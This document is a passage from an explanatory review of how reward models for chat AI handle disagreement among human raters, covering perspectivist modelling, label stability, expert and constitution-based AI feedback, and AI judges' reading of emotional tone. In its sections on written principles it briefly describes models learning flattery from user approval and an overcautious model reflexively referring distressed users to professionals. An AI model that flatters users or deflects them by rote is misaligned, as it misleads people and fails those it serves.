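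Small panels also make the shares unreliable. If the true split is 60–40, most of a panel of five random raters will take the minority view 32% of the time. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023) report in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* that most datasets have only 3 to 10 raters per item. Their method groups items that have similar wording, similar label shares or both, gives each item the average shares of its group, and trains a classifier on those averages. At its best, it predicted the spread of labels better than training on each item's raw shares in all six datasets they tried. The method relies on people disagreeing about similar texts in similar ways, so it may give an unusual message about a death the wrong shares.

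Where a dataset has only one label per pair, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimate the disagreement. They ask a language model to judge each pair ten times, and turn the number of votes $v$ for one of the replies into a margin:

$$m = \frac{|v - 5|}{5}$$

A unanimous result gives a margin $m$ of 1, and a 6–4 result gives 0.2. Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$, which pushes the two scores further apart when the simulated judges agree. To test this, three people estimated how many people in ten would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. On questions with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

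The gain is modest, and the method adds no new human feeling to the data. Padmakumar and colleagues call it a patch for cases where fresh labels cost too much, and acknowledge that it could misrepresent groups of users. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a later survey of more than 110 works, gives more reason for caution because it finds that language models' judgments compress human disagreement.

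### Modelling each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use a model that keeps raters' labels separate. A shared network turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each rater, called a head, uses them to predict that rater's label. Each head learns only from the texts its rater labelled, while the shared network learns from all the raters' labels. The model combines the predictions only at the end, if at all.

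They tried this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. The heads' majority vote matched the raters' majority label better than a model trained on majority labels did, scoring 59.5 against 57.3 on a measure where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. Disagreement between the heads also tracked disagreement between the raters better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the model trained on majority labels.

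The emotion results were weaker. In a set of Reddit comments with 82 raters, the separate heads did better on joy and sadness but worse on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Many raters had labelled too few comments, and some had never marked a particular emotion in the training data, so their heads had no examples of it to learn from. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues restricted the data to the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the separate heads did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of the scores overlapped. The method needs many labels from each rater, so a company whose raters each stay for an afternoon could not use it.

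Newer systems get around the shortage by representing each rater as a point in a shared space. Raters with similar habits are close together, so the model can learn about one from the others. According to Xu and Jurgens, this works for thousands of raters with few labels each, and the most successful methods share information between raters in a similar way.

Jury learning takes this approach and adds a choice about who counts. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 raters, most of whom had rated about 20 comments. The method has four steps:

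1. A person fills the seats of a jury, for example twelve, by naming the traits each juror should have.
2. The system draws matching raters from the dataset and predicts how each would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the rater's own record and the groups the rater belongs to.
3. It averages the predictions of the twelve jurors.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages, so that a few bad predictions do little harm.

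On the dataset's scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every juror. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-White jurors on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset's pool, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

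With suitable data, a company could fill half the seats of a condolence jury with people who had recently lost someone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to chat models. Its method learns a small set of basic reward functions shared by all raters, and a set of weights for each rater. Each rater's weighted mix of these functions is a personal reward model, which serves as a potential juror.

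### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model gives each reply a range of scores. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply, and predicts choices with

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Training fits both numbers to the recorded choices, and a large $\sigma$ marks a reply that people probably disagree about.

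Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which half of the labels came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness, with nothing in the data to show which was which. The replies explained 53% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 89% and 77% in models trained on only one kind of label, revealing that the data mixed two standards.

Votes alone do not determine these numbers, however. Fang and colleagues show that one can multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number without changing a single prediction. They fix the scale with two extra labels per reply, which record whether it clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a higher bar $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the normal curve that match the shares of people who say yes, then

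$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose 84% of people find a reply acceptable and 50% find it good. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean lies at the upper bar and the standard deviation equals the distance between the bars. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The method improved results on four datasets with split votes, but the labels still didn't include raters' own judgments of what was "good enough".

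A bell curve also fits divisive replies badly. In the example, 60% of raters would say that A clears both bars and 40% that it clears neither, so $z_1$ equals $z_2$ and the formula divides by zero. If the only data is A's 60–40 win over B, the model has to give A the higher mean, which is the original mistake.

Real disagreement often falls into clusters or opposed camps, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Its method draws many sample scores for each reply, so the distribution of scores can have more than one peak. Such distributions were more common where human raters disagreed more strongly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns several complete reward functions from pooled choices, without rater identities or predefined groups, and trains a separate chat model on each.

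Other researchers look after the group that fares worst. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a mixture of reward models and then pursues an egalitarian goal. In symbols, with $r_g$ for the reward of group $g$, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

In the example, always giving B guarantees every group a value of at least 0.9. The exact optimum gives A one time in eleven, which raises the guarantee to 0.91.

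The method therefore solves the example almost perfectly, but only because the example puts everyone's values on a common scale. The zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, and moving it for one group could change which group looks worst off. A small group with severe tastes could also determine the manner everyone gets. The method also requires sorting people into groups, which Gölz and colleagues see no hope of doing when the data are unlabelled and each person may have supplied only one comparison.

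### Objections and replies

Critics object that demographic groups are too coarse. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, inferring an individual's view from a group average, and note that demographics do not consistently explain differences between raters on tasks such as sentiment. A model with little data on a minority may reproduce a stereotype of it. Perspectivists can answer that their better methods model individuals. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) observes that the gains from information about raters often come from learning one rater's habits rather than patterns shared across a demographic group. Gordon and colleagues likewise predict each juror's judgment separately and show where it falls within the group.

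The answer is sound for the raters but incomplete for users. A detailed model of rater 31 is little help with a user who is a bereaved stranger unless something links the two people, usually a group they both belong to.

A deployed model must also send one reply, so somebody has to combine the views. Perspectivists mostly accept this. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues present late aggregation as an advantage, because the same trained model can then serve communities with different values. Gordon and colleagues see a benefit in requiring a person to choose the jury openly and letting them choose differently for different subjects. In one of their scenarios, a news site gives four of its jury seats to members of whichever group an article concerns.

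None of this shows which jury is right. Xu and Jurgens find that research on fairness in this field mostly reports gaps between groups without stating what outcome would be fair. Perspectivists have a good case that people who pool ratings also choose a jury, without saying so, when they hire the raters. Perspectivism offers less guidance on choosing well, and it costs more because it needs several raters per item and more information about each rater.

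The last objection is that some of the disagreement is carelessness. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose the same rate held for a choice between two replies, and that all the inconsistency came from people who guess. Guessers contradict themselves half the time, so they would make up half the pool. If everyone else preferred the same reply, the pool would split 75–25 without any real disagreement. A 60–40 split would be harder to explain this way, because 80% of the pool would have to be guessing.

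Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, also find that some assumptions about why raters disagree still need attention. Among the early papers, Aroyo and Welty give the most fully developed procedure. They first set aside the least clear items, so that raters aren't penalized for being assigned many of them. Then they compare each rater with the rest of the crowd and with every other rater individually. They reject only people who keep disagreeing with the crowd and generally agree with no one else, and they report that their measures are more than 90% effective. This test keeps raters who share a minority view but rejects an honest rater whose view no one else in the pool shares.

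Raters who agree with the majority can be careless too. Munir and colleagues describe raters in insecure jobs who, to avoid losing pay, give the answers they think the client wants. This makes a pool of raters look more united than it is. A check for carelessness also will not detect an attentive, honest rater who has no opinion about which condolence is better but has to pick one.

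## The view that many labels record no stable feeling

When a rater with no opinion picks one condolence message over another, the dataset records the choice in the same form as one the rater felt strongly about. Supporters of pooling would average that label with the others, and perspectivists would preserve it as one person's view. Ghafouri and colleagues think both groups should ask whether labels are preferences before asking how to combine them.

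The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that people's answers to political questions change between interviews largely because many of them have no real opinion and choose an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that when people answer the same questions twice, six months apart, typically only 45% to 55% give the same answer both times, and about 30% would do so by chance. If everyone either held a fixed opinion or guessed, these figures would mean that only 21% to 36% held a fixed opinion.

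Other political scientists blame the instability on the questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found that much of it disappears when they average a person's answers to many questions about the same broad issue. *Static stability and evolving constraint* reports surprisingly stable preferences in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. Raters' labels could be unstable for the same reason. A rater's single choice between two condolences may be nearly random, even if their liking for restraint shows clearly over many choices. If any two of a rater's choices correlate at 0.2, the average of 30 choices still has a reliability of 0.88.

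### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four classes. The examples in the table are scores out of 100 that one rater gave to the same exchange at different times.

| Class | What lies behind the label | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
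| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

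The second class comes from psychology, where people often form a preference only when asked, out of whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score, and they choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". A rater might judge the effusive condolence by the memory of a grandmother's funeral one day and by its length the next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such labels carry some information. If a rater picks A 75% of the time, engineers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Repeated questions can't reveal a preference behind a non-attitude, because the rater doesn't have one.

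Genuine preferences should last over time, survive a change of wording, fit the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does.

Consistent answers can also mislead, because raters may understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the question measures a different thing in each, which specialists in psychological measurement call non-invariance. Each rater could repeat the same answers every time and pass any repeat test. A perspectivist would then model their disagreement as a difference in taste, when the better remedy might be a clearer question, such as which reply would comfort them more. To detect the problem, researchers can ask raters how they understood the question. They can also test whether people from different groups answer it differently even when they match on the quality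 it should measure.

### Repeated scores in PRISM

The first evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 chat models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it.

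Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts in these data where the same rater had scored both. In 136 of the pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Their most striking case is the "Hello" exchange in the table, with its scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The 20% figure overstates the problem because the same prompt can receive different replies, which a careful rater should score differently. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and in 44 of those the same model had written both. Slider scores also normally vary somewhat, even when a rater's opinion is fixed. A standard deviation of about 8 points would produce gaps of 15 or more in 20% of pairs, but it wouldn't explain a jump from 10 to 100.

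Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected all 44 for their inconsistency, so the proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges could plausibly inspire a preference. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, largely because they saw no reason to prefer one score to another. That is debatable for emotional tone, because some people find a cheerful greeting like "Hi there!" irritating.

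The matching also did not cover the earlier conversation or the other replies on the rater's screen. These could differ, and either might change how a greeting comes across.

### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The second dataset has more ratings per item, but they are less closely related to emotional tone. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system for harm, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters saw only the requests, without any replies.

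Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for their wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across all raters, the two versions averaged 80 and 65. Random guessing would affect both versions alike, so the gap between the averages suggests that the wording itself influenced people's scores, provided that the requests really were equivalent.

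Their best-known result concerns majority verdicts, and it depends on a different measure. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores drawn at random from all the themes. No one rated anything twice for this measure. Suppose five requests about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives all five a 90 gets a ratio of 0, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gets a much higher ratio, even though the second may have read more carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at every level of harm, so the measure may penalise raters for distinguishing between those levels.

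Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their more detailed figures compare simulated panels of five drawn from all raters with panels drawn from only half of them. Of 150 verdicts, 17 flipped when the panels included only the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they included only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure matches the sum of these two counts, so removing the inconsistent raters seems by itself to have flipped about 11% of verdicts. The dataset contains an unusually large share of borderline requests, where a few votes can decide the verdict.

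The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so keeping only those raters would also shift the labels toward higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the filtered labels, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

Companies could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. In the statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the variation that these traits left unexplained, and the individual rater for about 11%. Some themes may contain more varied requests, but the result gives little support to the idea that a few bad raters cause the inconsistency.

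### Signs of stable preferences

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI model should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The participants then talked with four models without knowing which was which. In their first choices, they picked a model trained on everyone's PRISM labels 28.5% of the time and the generic model it started from 22.0% of the time. The advantage was similar in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a category the original data did not have.

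Purely random labels could not have produced that improvement. But the trained model also wrote longer replies, and length accounted for much of its advantage. A labeler's preference for longer replies can be very stable without reflecting much feeling.

Individual choices look less steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use when testing their reward model.

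People may answer more concrete questions more consistently. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay. All 24 repeat judgments of overall similarity were within one point of the original. Yet raters agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37). Perspectivists expect this pattern, in which each person's judgments stay consistent even though people disagree.

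### Noise models and attention checks

Engineers may reply that averaging already deals with guesses. In the invented example of the grieving user, 65% of choices went to the effusive reply. The figure would be the same if half the raters guessed and the other half preferred that reply by 80 to 20. The guesses would shrink the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.62, but the effusive reply would still win. Averages can also be very reproducible. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertising in chat replies, random halves of the data gave almost the same results, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. But as with the word norms, a reliable average does not show that individual raters agree.

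Averaging fails when people without an opinion lean the same way. Suppose half the annotators have no opinion but pick the longer, effusive reply 70% of the time, while 60% of the other half prefer the restrained one. The effusive reply then wins with $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55$ of the choices, although most people with an opinion prefer the restrained one.

A richer noise model could estimate how reliable each rater is, or how much each item invites error. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four classes need different treatments, which a single scale of noise would obscure. A more basic difficulty is that if raters judge each pair only once, someone who guesses and someone with unusual tastes may both match the majority half of the time. Repeat ratings separate them, because only the guesser will keep contradicting their own earlier choices. Better noise models are useful,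 but they need much the same data that Ghafouri and colleagues want companies to collect.

Labeling errors on close pairs do the most damage to a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing those on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Two polite condolences that differ only in tone are likely to form a close pair. Wu's test is harsher than ordinary guessing, however, because raters who guessed on the closest pairs would reverse only about half of the labels.

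Attention checks address only inattention. They might have caught the rater who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, but just 4 of the 44 PRISM cases were of this kind. Ansolabehere's *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* lists vague concepts and confusing wording alongside inattention as sources of error, and the first two can affect attentive people too. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures.

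Wu's experiment with human raters provides some indirect support. Fifty people chose between pairs of replies and explained their choices. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. They missed 91% of these swaps, and the explanations they wrote were about as long as their others and took about as much time, so a check on speed or effort would not have flagged them. But missing a swap doesn't prove that someone had no preference. People may forget a choice or trust the page, and some of the explanations still fitted the original choice.

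### A repeat-rating study of emotional tone

None of these experiments isolates tone. To isolate it, a study would need pairs of replies that give the same information at similar length but differ in warmth or arousal. Otherwise, a rater who always picks the longer reply would appear to have a stable emotional preference. The study would also need some pairs in which one reply is plainly rude, to measure how consistent the same raters are when the choice is easy.

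The same people would judge each pair twice, a week or two apart, with the order of the replies reversed the second time and a "no preference" option. Some raters would choose the more helpful reply and others the more comforting one, to test whether the two questions measure the same thing. A short questionnaire on mood and strain at each session would help explain changed answers. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) also recommends repeating ratings with different rater pools.

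Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20 forced choices, someone who guesses would match 15 or more of their earlier answers 2% of the time. Estimating a consistency rate of about 68% to within 3 percentage points would take roughly 930 repeated comparisons, and more if some raters are much steadier than others. A smaller routine check that repeats 5% of a 10,000-label dataset would cost $250 at 50 cents a label.

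Researchers could split the results the way Lauderdale and colleagues split political opinions, into ideology, stable personal views and instability. If two raters' scores for the warmth of single replies correlate at 0.3, and one rater's scores correlate at 0.7 with their own scores two weeks later, then about 30% of the variation is shared, 40% is personal but stable, and 30% is unstable. Averaging across raters would recover the shared part, and a model of each rater could learn the personal part. The unstable part would include guesses and slips, but also some real changes of feeling, for example in a rater who went to a funeral between the two sessions.

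## The view that experts and written principles should decide

A rater can be consistent and still be wrong about what helps a person in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Many people might find a reply that shared the user's alarm loyal and warm, but it would support a delusion. OpenAI teaches its models to take the fear seriously, state plainly that no aircraft can steal thoughts, and suggest talking to a doctor or a trusted friend. Clinicians have reasons for preferring that reply that a rater hired to compare chat replies may not know.

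People can also argue with a written standard. If a model is effusive because 65% of the choices in a dataset went to effusive replies, nobody outside the company can find out why, and the raters may not know either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, as something people can "read, inspect, and debate". A user who dislikes a reply can then check whether it is a fault or a deliberate choice. OpenAI expects to need such a document even for much more capable models, because intelligence alone does not determine how to weigh one value against another.

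### Training from AI feedback

Experts can't judge every pair of replies, because a reward model needs many thousands of labels. Companies therefore have a language model apply the written standard, in roughly these steps:

1. People write a principle, such as "Choose the reply that comforts the user without flattering them".
2. An AI judge receives the principle, a user's message and two replies, and picks the reply that fits the principle better.
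3. Software records the choice as a preference label.
4. Engineers fit a reward model to the labels and train the chat model on its scores, just as they do with human choices.

Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. Before the AI judging stage, the model criticised its own replies to harmful requests, rewrote them to fit a principle, and was trained on the rewrites. The AI judge labelled replies only for harmlessness, and human raters still judged helpfulness. Since raters often treat warmth as part of being helpful, these hired raters probably still determined much of the model's emotional manner in the first version.

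An AI judge can express its choice as a probability, and its confidence then strongly affects how often the trained model gives each reply. If a judge is 90% sure that the restrained condolence fits the principle better, the reward gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$. If the starting model gives each reply half of the time and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.2, the odds of the restrained reply become $9^5$, or about 59,000 to 1. The invented 70/30 pool of human raters produced odds of 22 to 1 for its favourite. Anthropic's researchers found their judge overconfident when it reasoned step by step before answering, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, the reward gap cannot exceed 0.41, and the restrained reply would appear about 88% of the time.

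### Warmth, flattery and emotional support

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they want Claude to appeal to people as a trusted friend does, whom people go back to because the friendship does them good and not out of compulsion. They say people often see flattery, like manipulation, as "corrosive", and they call moralising "disrespectful". They allow Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having "other beneficial sources of support".

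Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, partly because a model might learn the wrong lesson from a rule, even one that sounds clinically responsible. Suppose engineers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Askell and colleagues worry that the model would learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, which could make it colder in general.

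The constitution also gives businesses a say. A company that builds a product on Claude can instruct it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, and Claude should generally comply. If a bereaved customer wanted to talk about their loss, the company's preference would then generally come before the customer's.

OpenAI has moved away from prescribing a tone. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a 2025 version, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, with care as one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. According to KIberblick's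 *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI deleted most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely.

The new version still opposes flattery, which models can learn from users' approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the document criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and warning against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants.

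Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had removed references to kindness and reduced the prominence of "love humanity", and he objected to classing these as matters of style. His criticism is good evidence that people can dispute a written standard. If OpenAI had hired raters who preferred less warmth, critics would have had no deleted words to cite.

None of these passages shows which of the two condolences is better, however. A judge might mark down the effusive reply because it praises the user's strength, or because a program is claiming that its heart is breaking. But a reply could easily avoid those faults and still be long and intense. The instruction to follow relevant social norms doesn't help much either, because norms of mourning differ and somebody has to decide which are relevant. Askell and colleagues refer to humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in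 someone's life, which assumes broad agreement, just as pooled ratings do.

### How often clinicians agree

For its work on distress, OpenAI consulted a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the models' replies, or gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, and had outside experts review its definitions. Psychiatrists and psychologists then assessed more than 1,800 replies from an updated GPT-5 and older models in difficult conversations. The updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o about severe symptoms such as psychosis, 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer to people who seemed emotionally reliant on it.

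The clinicians agreed about whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many replies they approved of. If they approved of half, chance would produce 50% agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved of 80%, or of only 20%, chance would produce 68% agreement, and alpha would be only about 0.09 to 0.28. Both ranges are below the minimum of 0.667 that social scientists commonly require. However, OpenAI had chosen challenging conversations, which probably lowered agreement.

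A company's response to the disagreement should depend on its cause. If every reply has a correct verdict and clinicians make independent mistakes, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician is right about 85% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 94% of the time, and a larger panel would solve the problem. But if clinicians disagree because they belong to different schools of therapy, the verdict depends on which schools the company recruits from. Perspectivists raise the same difficulty about ordinary raters.

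Expertise also applies to only some conversations about feelings. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These cases deserve special attention because mistakes can do serious harm. Many other conversations about feelings don't involve illness. A clinician can recognise a dangerous reply to a bereaved user, but has less authority on whether that user would prefer a short reply or a long one.

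Even in OpenAI's chosen areas, some questions concern values as well as health. The company treats attachment to a chatbot as worrying when it comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and people may reasonably disagree about when it does. The answer also depends on age, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on developmental science and expert guidance.

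### Public input on the documents

Companies have tried to answer the complaint that their own staff write these standards. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers sought a sample representative of age, gender, income and region. They kept proposals with support across the main opinion groups and trained a small model on the resulting constitution. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own at the time.

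Selecting proposals that have broad support works well for rules such as a ban on threats. It works less well for emotional tone, because a proposal about how effusive condolences should be might divide people and so not be selected. The company would then still have to choose a tone.

OpenAI has also gathered public opinions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, and reported that they mostly agreed with it. The company credits public feedback with many of the changes since 2024, but employees still decide what the document says. Dozens of them have written parts of it, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group of staff approves the final text.

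A sample of 1,000 can represent a large population well on average and still reveal little about small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the sample has about 20 members, and the margin of error on a percentage for that group is around 22 points.

A more basic limitation is that participants often vote on general rules. Two people can both support "be compassionate" but choose different replies to the user whose mother has died. Asking them to judge actual replies would reveal the difference, but they would then be doing the same job as raters.

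### Whose feelings return through the AI judge

When an AI judge applies a principle that requires compassion, it relies on what it learned about how compassion sounds. It learned this from text that people wrote and, in most cases, from earlier preference labels. The feelings of hired raters can therefore influence its judgments indirectly, even if no rater sees the new replies.

In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges' readings of emotion with people's. They asked 19 language models, in Russian, for opinions on 500 subjects connected with 12 post-Soviet countries, including politicians, monuments and wars. Two AI judges scored the answers for valence, arousal and dominance, which here meant how powerful the answer made its subject seem. Fifteen people, three per answer, then rated 300 of the answers without seeing the judges' scores or the models' names.

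| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (alpha) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Correlation between the two AI judges | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Correlation between the judges' average and people's average | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Approximate ceiling on that correlation | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The ceiling in the last row follows from the disagreement among people. If alpha is treated as the correlation between two individual raters, even a perfect judge's scores should correlate with the average of three raters at no more than

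$$\sqrt{\frac{3\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}}$$

The judges come close to this limit on valence, so they read good and bad almost as well as the human ratings could show. They fall clearly short of it on arousal, so disagreement among people explains only part of the gap there. The judges are less reliable on arousal, the quality that most separates the two condolences.

Two answers about the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia differ in a similar way. YandexGPT, a Russian model, gave a measured answer about learning from the disaster, while Google's Gemma 4 described immeasurable suffering. Both answers scored as negative, at 0.20 and 0.05 on a valence scale from 0 to 1, but their arousal scores were further apart, at 0.60 and 0.95. Across all 19 models, average arousal ranged from 0.34 to 0.58 and average valence only from 0.61 to 0.76, so checking only valence would miss much of the difference in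 manner.

The judges also sometimes misread valence badly. They gave one answer about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan 0.90, close to the most positive score possible, while people gave it 0.43, which is slightly negative. The judges treated the answer's diplomatic wording as approval, while people read it as ambivalence. The judges also overrated arousal in an answer about the scientist Lotfi Zadeh, scoring it 0.50, twice the human score, because of phrases about an "enormous contribution". Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the judges responded more to surface markers of evaluation than to the force of the content.

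These examples were chosen because they were failures, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But these errors could do more damage in training than a judge's general tendency to score high. If a judge scores every reply too high by the same amount, the error cancels when it compares two replies, whereas a bonus for diplomatic or emotional phrases raises only the score of the reply that contains them. The chat model would then learn to use more of those phrases.

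The study covered opinions about public subjects, and its judges were fairly small models developed outside the region. Stronger judges may read emotion better, but that would not settle whose reaction they should match, and a June 2026 study of stronger judges shows why.

### AI judges and two cultures

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, tested six AI judges on 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Three judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came from American developers, and three came from Chinese developers. Five American and five Chinese raters answered an evaluative question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. Such judgments can differ between the two countries. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in mainland China.

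Members of each group agreed well with one another, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.74, but the two groups' average scores correlated at −0.12. Both groups recognised which culture an image depicted, so they were disagreeing about its merits. A company that checked its judge against only one group would have had a reliable measurement and no sign that the other group disagreed.

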